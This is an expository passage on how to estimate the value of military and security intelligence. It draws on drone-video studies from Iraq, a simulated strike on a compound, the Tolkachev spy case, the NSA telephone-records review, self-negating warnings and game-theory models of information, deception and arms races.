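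The finding about video in the "find" phase is harder to interpret. According to the team, a man's name typically came from intercepts, interrogations or captured documents rather than video. Video could still have ranked first if the team gave most weight to locating a man, but neither report explains how they weighed a name against a location. The companion report also words the result more cautiously, calling video critical in every phase and substantial relative to other sources.

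For each weak source, the team asked why it had contributed so little. There may have been too little of it, people may have used it badly, or it may have lacked some feature such as a direct link to troops on the ground. The sensor may also have been unable to see what mattered, in which case Whitlock and Strickland say no amount of money was likely to help. A budget official could not tell from a ranking alone whether a low-ranked source should get more money or less.

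### Searching roads for bombs

Ordinary ground units wanted more drone video too. In the summer of 2007 Admiral Fallon, who commanded US forces in the region, asked for a study of how they used it, because he did not want to supply more than they needed.

The team had tens of millions of telemetry readings from many types of drone. They divided the readings into activities by assuming that a camera had started a new task whenever its aim moved more than a set distance within a minute. For each activity, they worked out which unit it supported, how long it lasted and whether the camera had stared at one spot or searched a wide area. They then compared the time, place and target of the activities with those of the missions that ground forces had reported.

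Special operations forces had used video for relatively few tasks and stayed on each for a long time. Ordinary units had used it for many short tasks over large areas, including flying up and down roads to look for hidden bombs. These searches hardly ever worked, because an insurgent could plant a bomb quickly and a buried bomb was very hard to see from the air. Soldiers and other people on the ground found the overwhelming majority of the bombs that were found and cleared. The cameras' share would be even smaller if the count included bombs that nobody found until they exploded.

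The definition of decision value explains why so many flights could have little value. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 10 percent chance of a bomb on a stretch of road and that the camera would spot one bomb in a hundred. After a flight that shows nothing, the chance is still 9.9 percent, so the patrol would take the same precautions and the flight would be worth nothing to it. The rare successes raise the average value of a flight only slightly.

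Whitlock and Strickland conclude more broadly that drone video did much more for raids than for protecting troops, a view that senior commanders in Iraq at first resisted. Troops are nearly always exposed to attack, so the demand for video to protect them has no natural limit, and each hour of it achieves very little. Raids, by contrast, are limited in place and time. They also suggest that using drones to support raids might even protect troops better in the long run.

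### What a match can show

Before these studies, the most common way to evaluate large collection systems was "user satisfaction", the share of collection requests a system met. According to the Defense Science Board, that measure depends heavily on whether the requests were sensible and does not show whether the information affected any outcome. Matching records to raids is a clear improvement because it at least starts from something the consumer did.

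Matching records to results also counts the failures and the effort behind each success, which commanders seldom see. In 2008, militia in the Sadr City district of Baghdad fired rockets and mortars at the Green Zone, where the US embassy was. Videos of armed Predators hitting the launch teams persuaded several senior leaders that armed drones were essential. The consultants expected the records to confirm this, but found that ground radars had located most of the launches and helicopters had made most of the attacks. The Predators flew above the helicopters in crowded airspace, so somebody had to clear the air below before a Predator could fire.

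A match can still arise by chance. Suppose the intelligence files hold an average of one stray coordinate per square kilometre, scattered at random. Two circles with a radius of 100 metres overlap when their centres are within 200 metres of each other, so a given house has a 12 percent chance of an accidental match. With a radius of 500 metres, the chance is 96 percent. If a source's matches increased sharply when the team widened the circle, many of them were probably accidental. If they barely increased, the source was identifying the right houses. The wider circle was therefore a useful check, but neither report gives the number of matches at either distance.

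Matching also favours sources that record constantly. A camera that logs its aim every five seconds makes 17,280 entries a day, while an informant may supply one address in a month. Comparing times as well as places reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

A harder problem is that drones are often sent to places that other sources have already identified. Suppose intercepted calls lead the task force to 100 houses, and it has a drone watch each one before the raid. All 100 raids will match the video. If only 60 of the intercepts gave a location accurate enough to count as a match, the calls will match only 60 raids, although none of the raids would have happened without them. Checking which source came first helps show what started the search, but not whether watching the house changed the decision to raid. The number of matches would be the same whether the troops used the video to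 learn when the target was home or ignored it.

Other gaps make video look less useful than it was. The catalogue listed only raids that took place. If a commander watched a house, saw just a family and called off the raid, the catalogue would have no entry for it, although video may have been worth most in such cases. In the Abbottabad compound example, all the value of waiting for better intelligence came from the chance of calling off a mistaken raid.

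Some records come closer to the inputs that the value-of-information formula needs. Between 2008 and 2010 the consultants went through mission summaries from aircraft carrying the moving-vehicle radar. Another sensor checked about one track in five and confirmed something suspicious in only 10 percent of those checks. That 10 percent is the probability that a warning is right, which the base commander had to calculate from her informant's error rates. At that rate, sending a drone to check is worthwhile only if a confirmed sighting is worth more than ten times the other work the drone gives up. The radar's hit rate can't be calculated from the summaries, because they don't list the insurgents it missed.

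A successful raid is also only a proxy for what the government wanted, a better outcome of the war. Capturing a man may cripple his network, or a deputy may replace him within a week, and valuing every successful raid equally hides this difference. The same problem arose in the 1974 missile study, which put a price on targets that the bombers could no longer destroy.

Some units received more intelligence support than others, and Whitlock and Strickland argue that these differences amount to useful "natural experiments". Special operations forces received far more support and succeeded far more often. But they also had different training and usually pursued specific people, so they might have done better even with the same number of drones as other units.

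Some critics say that studies like these only describe the last war. The reply in this research is that following a person in civilian clothes through a busy city is much the same problem in any country, and that a few factors, such as the terrain and how many people use phones, account for most of the differences. This is plausible for cameras but less so for informants, as an example from the same research shows. In about 2005, US troops would clear an area and leave, and insurgents then punished anyone who had helped them. Once the strategy changed and troops began to stay, more Iraqis were willing to talk and informants became more useful, so a ranking made in 2005 would have misjudged informants by 2007.

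Nobody outside the government can check most of this, because the data remain classified and the public summaries give no scores for the 13 capabilities. The consultants' findings embarrassed the supporters of expensive systems, so they were not simply defending their client's equipment. They did, however, have a commercial interest in the method's reputation, and the summaries recommend buying more such studies. The Defense Science Board cites a cautionary example from the Second World War, when analysts at Britain's Bomber Command, influenced by its forceful commander, Arthur Harris, overestimated how much the bombing of German cities had damaged morale and the economy.

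### What the studies changed in the budget

The strongest claim is in the foreword to Whitlock and Strickland's companion report, which says the evaluations "directly shaped multi-billion dollar investment decisions", some in favour of a system and some against. Strickland is one of the foreword's two signatories.

The raid study was at least well timed. Its first results arrived in May 2007, while the Pentagon was preparing its budget proposals, and it finished before the president's budget was final in December. The Defense Science Board says the Pentagon and the special operations forces used the study to adjust what they bought and how they operated, and lists it among past decisions that operations research had helped. But the board did not review specific programmes and names no purchase that the study caused or stopped. Edge Consulting was also one of the organisations that briefed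 the board.

The best-known endorsement came from General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 6 April 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the main decisions he would recommend to the president for the 2010 defense budget (Gates, *DoD Budget Press Briefing*, 2009). When a reporter asked what analysis lay behind the decisions, Cartwright said that the work that operations researchers in the field had done on intelligence systems had made the budget "as quantitative as ever I have seen in one of these budget developments" (Department of Defense, *Gates and Cartwright Q&A*, 2009).

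He didn't name a study or a system. Whitlock and Strickland say their work was among the analysis he meant, which is likely, since he had sponsored it and heard the results in his office. As a satisfied client, he was also not an independent judge of it.

The published accounts leave out whether the task force received its 30 systems and whether the 2006 study saved any money. If it did, growth in the drone fleet soon far outweighed the saving of four to eight systems. Gates later said that the military had increased its number of drones twenty-five-fold.

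The clearest change documented by an outside source is in how the Army states its needs. Drawing on the studies, the consultants and the Army's intelligence staff expressed those needs as packages of sensors, sized for the area a unit must watch and the missions it carries out, instead of as hours of video. In February 2012 the House intelligence committee urged the Army to adopt the idea immediately because it made costs and benefits easier to compare.

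Gates had his own reasons for moving money toward drones. In an April 2008 speech, he described wrenching changes in a military that until recently had prepared almost entirely for big wars. That year the Pentagon set up a task force to get more surveillance equipment into the field. When the reporter asked about the analysis behind the 2010 budget, Gates answered before Cartwright and said the decisions came directly from the National Defense Strategy.

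## Estimating what would have happened without the intelligence

The consultants who matched intelligence records to raids in Iraq could show which sources had pointed to a house, but not what the troops would have done without them. Decision analysts call that course of events the counterfactual. They cannot observe it, but they can estimate it by simulating an operation on a computer and changing only the amount of intelligence, or by reconstructing a real case and judging how it would otherwise have gone.

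### A simulated watch on a compound

The US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation, what the Predator drone and its successor, the Reaper, were worth to American operations in and around the Middle East. In *Assessing the Value of Intelligence Collected by U.S. Air Force Airborne Intelligence*, Tingstad, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021) concluded that the Air Force had no consistent way to answer such a question for any aircraft, so they proposed one. Demand for surveillance did not show its worth, because units tended to ask for more whether or not they had learned anything from earlier flights.

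Their method has five steps. An Air Force analyst first identifies the decision that the assessment will inform, such as whether to move a drone from one region to another. The analyst then chooses indicators of cost and benefit, collects data on them, and analyses the data or simulates the operation. The last step is to take the result back to the decision-maker.

The benefit indicators cover relevance and use. To measure relevance, the team suggests rating each piece of information "none" if the consumer already had it and had confirmed it, "low" if it confirms something already known, "medium" if it is new but lacks a critical detail such as a location, and "high" if it is new and complete. This scale measures novelty more than decision value. Confirmation rates "low", even though it could greatly help a commander who is 60 percent sure of a target and will act only at 80 percent. A complete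 new report rates "high" even if it describes a house that nobody would raid.

To assess use, the team looks for results that good decisions tend to produce, such as how many targets operators identified or how long they took to find a lost one again. Tactics, weapons and the pace of fighting also affect these numbers. Comparing similar operations with and without surveillance would help, but the Air Force's records are often too incomplete. In a simulation, the analysts control these other factors.

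The simulated mission was to kill one wanted man in a rural training compound of eight buildings, which he shared with 20 other insurgents and 20 civilians. Everyone moved between buildings at random times. Drone operators could see people only in the open, so they had to keep track of who had gone into which building. The operators had a 95 percent chance of telling a person in view apart from the others. The rules allowed no civilian casualties, so the operators called a strike only when they believed the man was in a building without civilians.

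The team ran the mission hundreds of times for each combination of drones and weather. Light cloud blocked about a quarter of the view and medium cloud half. The table gives the results, in percent, after the operators' picture of the compound had settled. A missed chance is a time when the man was away from civilians but the operators did not know it.

| Sky | Drones | Civilians correctly located | Strikes that hit the man and no civilians | Strikes that hit civilians | Chances missed |
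|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 79 | 56 | 38 | 36 |
| Clear | 2 | 92 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| Clear | 3 | 96 | 93 | 7 | 5 |
| Light cloud | 1 | 70 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| Light cloud | 2 | 85 | 67 | 29 | 25 |
| Light cloud | 3 | 91 | 80 | 19 | 15 |
| Medium cloud | 1 | 61 | 28 | 60 | 65 |
| Medium cloud | 2 | 73 | 48 | 43 | 42 |
| Medium cloud | 3 | 83 | 60 | 35 | 30 |

The remaining strikes hit a building with neither the man nor any civilians in it, so the civilian count understates how often strikes went wrong. With one drone and a clear sky, the operators had lost track of about four of the 20 civilians, any of whom could have been in the building they hit.

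The team also added tips from another source, such as an informant, about which building someone was in. With one drone and a clear sky, tips about the wanted man alone cut missed chances from 36 to 17 percent but raised clean strikes only from 56 to 57 percent. Adding tips about the civilians raised clean strikes to 73 percent. Most bad strikes came from losing track of civilians, so knowing more about the wanted man did little to prevent them.

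With the tips, the team tested 27 combinations. Only five would satisfy a commander who insisted on a 90 percent chance of hitting no civilians. All five used more than one drone, and none worked in medium cloud.

Tingstad and colleagues conclude that each extra drone adds value, but less than the one before. The clean-strike rate in a clear sky follows this pattern, rising by 27 points with the second drone and 11 with the third, but decision value may not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clean strike is worth 100, a strike that hits any civilian is worth −300, and everything else is worth 0. A strike would then be worth −59 on average with one drone, 35 with two and 74 with three. The commander would never strike on one drone's evidence, so the first drone adds nothing to the value of this decision, the second adds 35 and the third adds 39. In medium cloud, even three drones add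 nothing.

In a simulation the analysts know both what the operators believed and where everyone was, so they can count the occasions when the operators rightly held fire because they knew that the man was with civilians. In clear skies, the operators recognised 57 percent of those occasions with one drone and 95 percent with three. The catalogue of raids in Iraq had no entries of this kind. The team uses the term "broken clocks" for cases in which operators rightly held fire for the wrong reason, usually because they were watching the wrong building.

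The simulation also showed that the time to strike is a misleading indicator. It depended mainly on when people happened to move, more than on the number of drones. Operators who struck too early did so because they wrongly believed that the man was away from civilians, so an assessor who rewarded speed would reward those mistakes.

The results are optimistic because nobody entered or left the compound or tried to deceive the operators, and because the team assumed that the people handling the video made no further errors and combined the drones' reports perfectly. The comparison also starts at one drone, so it estimates what a second and third would add but not what would happen with none. Without drones, a real commander might send troops or leave the man alone, and the value of the first drone depends on which. The designers of a simulation have to choose this counterfactual themselves,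 although the simulation makes their choice explicit.

### What a Soviet engineer saved the Air Force

Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, gave the CIA secret documents on Soviet aircraft and weapons from 1978 until the KGB arrested him in 1985. The US Air Force estimated that his material had saved it about $2 billion in research and development. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Gus Hathaway, one of the CIA officers who handled the case, had asked for the estimate.

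Accounts differ on what period the figure covers. Government Executive's *The True Story of the Soviet Engineer Who Became a Spy* (2015) dates it to 1979 and says it covers his first year alone. Dujmovic (2016), reviewing David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* in the CIA's journal, dates it to mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. The $2 billion could therefore be the return on one year of spying or about four. The CIA's own article, *A Look Back … The Execution of a “Great Spy”*, says only that he saved billions.

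The best evidence about the counterfactual comes from the people who used the documents. According to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), which drew on the CIA's files, a senior military recipient wrote in March 1979 that satellites and intercepts would not supply the same details for many years, if ever. Two months later, at a three-day CIA seminar, military representatives said that the data had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". These accounts imply that without the documents, the Air Force would have designed its equipment from guesses about Soviet radar and learned the truth years later.

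Turning that delay into dollars assumes that the Air Force would otherwise have spent the money. If it would instead have skipped some of the research and accepted weaker aircraft, the documents improved the aircraft rather than saving that money. The estimate also leaves out any benefit in war. Dujmovic repeats Hoffman's point that US fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without losing any fighters to them, but says that Tolkachev's information was only one of many reasons.

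Tolkachev heard on the radio that the Soviet Union would have to spend $3 billion re-equipping its MiG-25 fighters because a pilot had flown one to Japan in 1976. He reasoned that several million dollars was a fair price for information about the new equipment. He based this price on what losing secrets cost the Soviet Union, which can differ greatly from what they are worth to the United States. The CIA eventually agreed to pay him a salary equal to the US president's, which doesn't measure either value.

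Hathaway had a stake in the answer because he had pressed headquarters to contact Tolkachev. Headquarters had refused for more than a year because the KGB often sent false volunteers to expose CIA officers. The $2 billion is the value of one volunteer who turned out to be genuine. Headquarters had to decide whether to answer an unknown man with a note, so the expected value of answering has to account for the fakes. Even if only one such volunteer in a hundred were as good as Tolkachev, the average gain would be $20 million per volunteer, before subtracting the officers and methods lost to the other 99.

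Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was a KGB deception. Dujmovic calls the theory speculative, but if it were true, the documents might have misled American designers and had negative value.

Dujmovic also retells an older story about pricing intelligence. CIA director Allen Dulles reportedly asked his chief of espionage, Frank Wisner, what he would have paid for a U-2 spy-plane photograph that showed fewer Soviet bombers than Washington had feared, and Wisner said about a million dollars. But the photograph published with the story dates from late 1959, more than three years after earlier U-2 pictures had settled the question. If Dulles meant that photograph, it was worth nothing to any decision about bombers.

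### Whether the telephone records changed a case

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, also asked whether investigators would have known the same things without a surveillance programme. The National Security Agency had been collecting the numbers, times and lengths of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, but not what anyone said. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended it and a separate programme aimed at foreigners with a list of 54 cases to which the two had contributed. Twelve involved the telephone records.

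The board, which had access to classified material, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

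The Air Force considered what it would have lacked without Tolkachev, while the board considered what the FBI would still have had, including its own informants and its power to demand the records of particular suspects. The board's test would also lower the value of some of Tolkachev's material. The military recipient who praised it in March 1979 also wrote that it agreed fully with what photographs and intercepts had already shown. The overlap could help to show that he was genuine, but designers could learn only from the parts that were new.

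Supporters of the intelligence put forward the cases in both instances, which makes the board's finding stronger and the Air Force's weaker. If an examiner with access to the files finds that none of the officials' best examples made a difference, the cases they left out are unlikely to be better. But large benefits in chosen examples are weak evidence of what the average spy contributes.

The telephone records also gave investigators extra leads on suspects they already knew and helped show that some foreign plots had no American participants. Ruling out a connection has decision value if it frees agents to work on something else. The board accepted that this could help, but thought the programme largely duplicated what the FBI was already doing.

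Rachel Brand, one of two members who dissented from much of the report, argued that a preventive programme should not have to prove that it had already stopped an unknown attack. The arithmetic partly supports her. If the records made the difference in one plot every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing no success in seven years would be 70 percent. If they did so once a year, it would be about 0.1 percent. Seven years without a success therefore rules out a programme that often stops attacks, but not one that might rarely stop a terrible one. Whether a rare success would justify the programme depends on how much harm it prevented and how much privacy everyone lost.

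### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

If a warning leads to preparations that deter an attack, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the warning was right. Roonemaa and Epner (2023), in *How Estonia's Military Intelligence Secretly Helped Ukraine*, interviewed Colonel Margo Grosberg, General Martin Herem's intelligence chief, as he retired. By Grosberg's account, Herem told him that failure was written into his job description. To explain why, Herem imagined that Estonia had mobilised thousands of men for months and no attack had come. "We will never know why the war didn't start," Herem said, because the preparations might have scared Russia off.

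Herem added that a commander could hardly ask the government to mobilise a second time. One apparent false alarm could therefore make the next warning worthless, even if both warnings were correct.

Riehle describes the same problem in counterintelligence. An analyst warns that a foreign service is targeting an agency, the agency tightens its security, and the threat diminishes. A reviewer who checks the forecast a year later may mark it wrong. Scholars call such a forecast a self-negating prophecy.

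These forecasts can make good analysts look badly calibrated. The general from the earlier example loses 100 if war catches him unprepared and 40 if it meets a mobilised army, plus 10 whenever he mobilises. Analysts warn him that the chance of war is 30 percent if he does nothing. If mobilising deters two attacks in three, war follows only 10 percent of the warnings he acts on. His expected loss is then 14 if he mobilises and 30 if he waits, so the warning is worth 16, twice its value when mobilising deterred nobody.

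Someone scoring the analysts would see that events they had called 30 percent likely happened only 10 percent of the time, and would conclude that they exaggerate. Suppose the agency corrects for this, as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts, and reports 10 percent. The general would now expect to lose 10 by waiting and about 11.3 by mobilising, so he would wait. But the real chance of war would still be 30 percent, so the correction would make the forecasts worse, raise his expected loss from 14 to 30, and destroy all the value of the warning.

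Leaving out the forecasts that somebody acted on would avoid this mistake, but it would leave only those that consumers ignored or could do nothing about. These might be easier or harder to get right than the rest, and they exclude most of the warnings with any decision value. Asking analysts to write "30 percent if we do not mobilise" makes clear what they are forecasting, but nobody can score that forecast once the army has mobilised.

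Russia's failed attempt to land troops near Kyiv shows how hard it is to estimate the value of intelligence. On 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eighteen transport planes carrying about 1,000 Russian airborne troops left Pskov for Hostomel airport. Ukrainian forces shelled the runway, and a Russian helicopter apparently crashed on it. The planes circled and went home. Two sources told Roonemaa and Epner that Estonian military intelligence had warned Ukraine before the troops boarded. Grosberg would neither confirm nor deny this, but said that the war might look totally different if the planes had landed.

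A forecast that the planes would land at Hostomel would have been wrong, perhaps because the Estonian warning worked. But Ukrainian troops were already fighting for the airport and might have shelled the runway anyway. The investigator Christo Grozev also drew public attention to the planes when they were about halfway there. If Ukraine would otherwise have learned of them from him, the warning was worth whatever Ukrainian forces achieved with the extra time, which was at least half a flight. The warning was worth nothing to the decision to shell the runway if they would have done so just as early without it.

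## When the other side reacts

The base commander's calculation assumes that an attack comes on one night in ten whatever she knows about it. But an enemy decides whether to attack, and he may decide differently if he learns that she has an informant. The proof that free information can't have negative value doesn't apply when the enemy can react this way, and accurate, free information can then leave both sides worse off.

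### When both sides are better off not knowing

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger state would win a war, but neither knows which is stronger, so each puts its chance of winning at 50 percent. They can settle by taking 50 each, or either can start a war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory and each side loses 20 in the fighting, so the stronger state ends up with 80 and the weaker with −20.

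While neither state knows which is stronger, each has an even chance of gaining 80 from a war or losing 20. War is worth 30 to each on average, so both settle for 50. Now suppose both receive a satellite photograph that shows which is stronger. The stronger state expects 80 from a war and attacks. Before the photograph arrived, each state was equally likely to be the stronger one, so its expected result falls from 50 to 30. The photograph is therefore worth −20 to each state, which equals the damage the war does to each.

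The commander was safe from this because she could always ignore a message. The stronger state could ignore the photograph too, but it has no reason to, and the weaker state knows that.

The harm can occur even if only one state can see the photograph. The table shows what each state can expect if only state A may look.

| Who knows which state is stronger | State A expects | State B expects |
|---|---|---|
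| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| A, and B doesn't suspect | 65 | 15 |
| A, and B knows that A has looked | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 30 | 30 |

If A looks secretly, it attacks when stronger, settles when weaker, and gains 15. If B knows that A has looked, an offer to settle would show B that A is weaker, so B would attack. War then follows whichever side is stronger, and A's knowledge is worth −20 to A even though B never saw the photograph.

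Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, studied a similar situation from the point of view of a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. They ask which outcomes he could bring about by choosing what to reveal, and derive the value of his information from the answer. In the dispute over territory, neither state would pay him to publish the photograph, and each would pay up to 20 to stop him. A would pay up to 15 for a private copy, but B would outbid A because B would lose 35 if A got one secretly. The photograph is therefore valuable to its owner mostly because of the damage it could do.

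When several people are choosing, information can produce almost any pattern of gains and losses. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *I Don't Want to Know!*, give examples in which it helps everyone, helps only the person who receives it, helps only the person who doesn't, or hurts both. The only safe class they found is zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, provided the players start with the same beliefs. The territorial dispute is not zero-sum because a war destroys 40. If fighting destroyed nothing, the photograph would still lead to war, but each state would expect 50 as before.

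Even in this safe kind of contest, a rival's reaction reduces the value of information. Ponssard (1974), in *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations*, describes two firms that set prices for a new product, one after the other, without knowing whether the market is good or bad. The two are equally likely, and the first firm expects a profit of 3.5. It could learn which is true from a market study. On Ponssard's figures, the study would be worth 1 to the first firm if the second never found out about it, about 0.55 if the second knew that the study existed but not what it found, and nothing if the result were public.

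To get even that much, the first firm must sometimes act against what it knows. If it always set a low price in a good market and a high one in a bad market, the other firm could infer the result from its price. Its best plan is to set the low price 8 times in 11 when the market is good and 2 times in 11 when it is bad. An army that has broken an enemy's code has the same problem, since acting on every message would show the enemy that the code was broken.

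### What drives the result

In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an earlier case, with no fighting, in which people would pay to remain ignorant. He imagined a community that trades claims to next year's corn, where everyone will have 200 units if the year is good and 80 if it is bad. Someone who learned privately that the year would be good could sell his claims on a bad year, which he alone knows to be worthless, and use the money to raise his holding from 200 to 333. If everyone learned it, the price of good-year claims would rise at once, nobody would gain by trading, and each person would still have 200, so the news would be worthless to the community.

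A public forecast can do harm when people own different things and it comes out before they can trade. Suppose one farmer's land yields 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and his neighbour's does the opposite. If wet and dry years are equally likely, they can agree to share, and each is sure of 50. Once a perfect forecast is out, the farmer who will have the good harvest has no reason to share. Each still gets 50 on average, but in any one year gets either 100 or nothing. Hirshleifer showed that a community of cautious people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. The forecast could still be worth having if it let them plant a different crop and the gain outweighed the lost insurance.

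The even settlement between the two states is also a kind of insurance, and the photograph destroys it. Hirshleifer's farmers lose only their protection against risk, but the states also lose 40 in a war. Whether they go to war depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that the division is fixed. If the states can bargain after seeing the photograph, the weaker one can offer the stronger 80 or a little more, and both will prefer that to war. Before the photograph is taken, each state then expects to get about 50 on average, so the photograph does no harm to a state that cares only about the average. A cautious state would still prefer no photograph, because the photograph exposes it to a gamble between about 80 and about 20.

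The photograph would be harmless if, before it arrived, the states signed a settlement that neither could break. Hirshleifer's result changes in the same way when people trade before the news comes out.

The harm a photograph does also depends on the cost of war. With a fixed division, the stronger state attacks whenever war costs it less than 50, and the loss to each side equals that cost. A photograph therefore does little harm when war costs little, the most harm when war costs just under 50, and none above 50, because nobody would fight. So the formula's error can be large or zero, depending on facts about the rival that the commander's kind of calculation leaves out.

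### Intelligence as part of an arms race

In *The Value of Military Intelligence*, Pecht and Tishler (2012) model rival governments that each divide a fixed budget among civilian spending, weapons, intelligence, and research that helps weapons and intelligence work together. Each government's welfare is C^w × S^(1−w), where C is civilian spending, S is security, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to civilian life. Security is the government's own military strength divided by its rival's strength as the government perceives it.

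Intelligence enters in three ways. It improves the government's estimate of its rival, it makes its own weapons more effective and the rival's less so, and superiority over the rival's intelligence helps to deter him. Pecht and Tishler first isolate the estimate. A government that faces a rival with strength Y acts as if that strength were

Y × (1 + λσ / (σ + k))

where *k* is its spending on intelligence. λ measures how conservative its decision-makers are, and is the safety margin they add when they know nothing. With λ = 1 and no intelligence, they count every enemy tank as two. σ measures how inefficient the intelligence service is, and equals the amount of spending that would halve the margin.

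From this they derive that a government should spend money on intelligence only if σ is less than (1 − w) × λ/(1 + λ) × B/h, where B is the budget and h is the price of intelligence. Spending is therefore more likely to be worthwhile for a government that is rich, cautious and concerned with security, and that can buy intelligence cheaply.

The table shows how the best amount varies with efficiency. It uses the budget of 50, the prices of 1 and the weight of 0.6 from Pecht and Tishler's numerical examples, with λ set to 1.

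| Spending needed to halve the margin (σ) | Best spending on intelligence | Share of the margin that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 26% |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 66% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 88% |
| 10 or more | 0 | 100% |

A government should spend little on intelligence if its intelligence service is excellent, because it soon learns enough, or if the service is very poor, because the money would be wasted. The size of an intelligence budget is therefore a poor guide to how good the service is.

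This part of the model does not measure decision value, though. The government spends 60 percent of the money left after intelligence on civilian goods and 40 percent on weapons, even if it learns that the enemy has fewer tanks than it feared. The gain in welfare comes only from feeling safer. The model also assumes that the government starts by overestimating its rival and that intelligence can only reduce the estimate, so it doesn't cover a service that finds more tanks than expected.

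Pecht and Tishler account for the rival by making military strength depend on the ratio of the two governments' intelligence spending. If both double their spending, the ratio stays the same and neither gains a military advantage. They call this a knowledge race.

They could not solve the full model with a formula, so they explored it with numerical examples. When one government's budget grows, it spends more on intelligence, and its rival slowly does the same. When its intelligence becomes more effective, it also spends more, but the rival increases its own spending even more to compensate for having less effective intelligence. The first government's welfare rises and the rival's falls. If one government becomes more conservative, both spend more on intelligence, leaving less for civilians, and both are worse off as long as no war breaks out. Part of the return on good intelligence may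 therefore come from making a rival spend more to keep up.

### Israel and Syria

Pecht and Tishler applied a simplified version of the model to Israel and Syria from 1996 to 2009. Syria published no figures for intelligence spending and Israel's were incomplete, so Pecht and Tishler assumed a share of each country's defence budget. For Israel they used 6 percent at the start of the period, 7 percent from 2001 and 9 percent from 2005. For Syria they used 4 percent, then 5 percent from 2000 and 7 percent from 2007. They then looked for the parameters that came closest to making each government's spending the best it could have chosen.

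| | Israel | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of weapons on military strength | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Effect of intelligence on military strength | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Conservatism (λ) | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Inefficiency of intelligence (σ) | 0.22 | 8.53 |

The first two rows are elasticities. An elasticity of 0.16 means that 1 percent more intelligence raises military strength by about 0.16 percent. On these figures, intelligence had more than twice as much effect for Israel as for Syria, but weapons had a far larger effect than intelligence for both. Without any intelligence, Israel would have overestimated Syria's strength by 22 percent and Syria would have overestimated Israel's by 53 percent.

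The method can't show whether either government spent the right amount, because it assumes that both did and infers the usefulness of intelligence from their spending. A wasteful intelligence budget would therefore make intelligence look very useful. Part of Israel's advantage probably comes from the assumption that it gave intelligence a larger share of its defence budget. When Pecht and Tishler repeated the exercise with other shares and other measures of the defence budget, Israel's intelligence always came out more effective, by a factor of between 1.17 and 7.21. The figures for conservatism and inefficiency varied too much to support a firm conclusion.

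Pecht and Tishler also projected the rivalry over the 20 years from 2010. Israel's advantage in military strength would shrink slightly if both budgets grew by 5 percent a year, and widen if Syria's grew by only 2 percent. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011 and made both projections obsolete. The model also assumes that each government knows what the other spends on intelligence and responds to it. Pecht and Tishler had to guess Syria's figure, and neither government probably knew the other's exactly.

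### Deception as a change in the error rates

A rival can also respond by making the information less reliable. The value of the commander's informant depends on his hit rate and his false-alarm rate. The enemy can lower the hit rate by hiding his preparations, or raise the false-alarm rate by faking them. Faking works better against this commander, because she is more sensitive to the false-alarm rate.

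In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose intelligence services were already concentrating on those two armies. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, says the services saw the enemy's movements but misinterpreted them as an "exercise". Frequent exercises near a border make this mistake more likely, even if the army hides nothing. Suppose troop movements precede 80 percent of attacks, but exercises also cause them on 40 percent of quiet nights. The movements are then as useless to the commander as the informant with the same error rates.

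Deception does more damage when the victim does not notice it. Suppose the enemy has secretly recruited the informant, who now keeps quiet before every real attack and still raises an alarm on 10 percent of quiet nights. If the commander goes on trusting him, she loses 1.8 a night to needless alerts. If she finds out, she can ignore him and lose nothing. A deceiver's safest aim is to make the reports unrelated to the truth, because if the informant lied every night, she could notice the pattern and reverse his reports.

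The enemy's ability to react weakens the case for estimating a source's error rates from past records. A weather forecaster's record is a good guide to his next forecast because the weather doesn't react to it. A source's record shows how often he was right when the enemy had no reason to mislead him, or chose not to. An enemy planning one large surprise might first let a source be right about small matters. The commander can still use the formula, but she has to judge how the error rates would change when the stakes are highest.

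*Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019) models a weak state that may be building a nuclear bomb and a strong state that may attack to stop it. The strong state's intelligence system reports "bomb" or "no bomb" and is right with some probability, say 90 percent. If the weak state builds, it also tries to disrupt the system, and a successful disruption makes the two reports equally likely. If disruption works half the time, the hit rate falls from 90 percent to 70 percent. The false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent, because a state with no bomb wants the report to be accurate.

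In this model, disruption hurts the weak state, because the strong state knows how likely disruption is to succeed and stops trusting reports of "no bomb". In one example, raising the chance of successful disruption from zero to 50 percent raises the probability that the weak state builds from 67 to 77 percent, but lowers its average result from 0.25 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is an undisturbed bomb and 0 is a bomb that brings an attack. With disruption at 50 percent, the strong state attacks regardless of the report if its intelligence is less than about 69 percent accurate. By the model's formulas, the strong state's average result also falls, from about 0.47 to 0.39 on its own scale.

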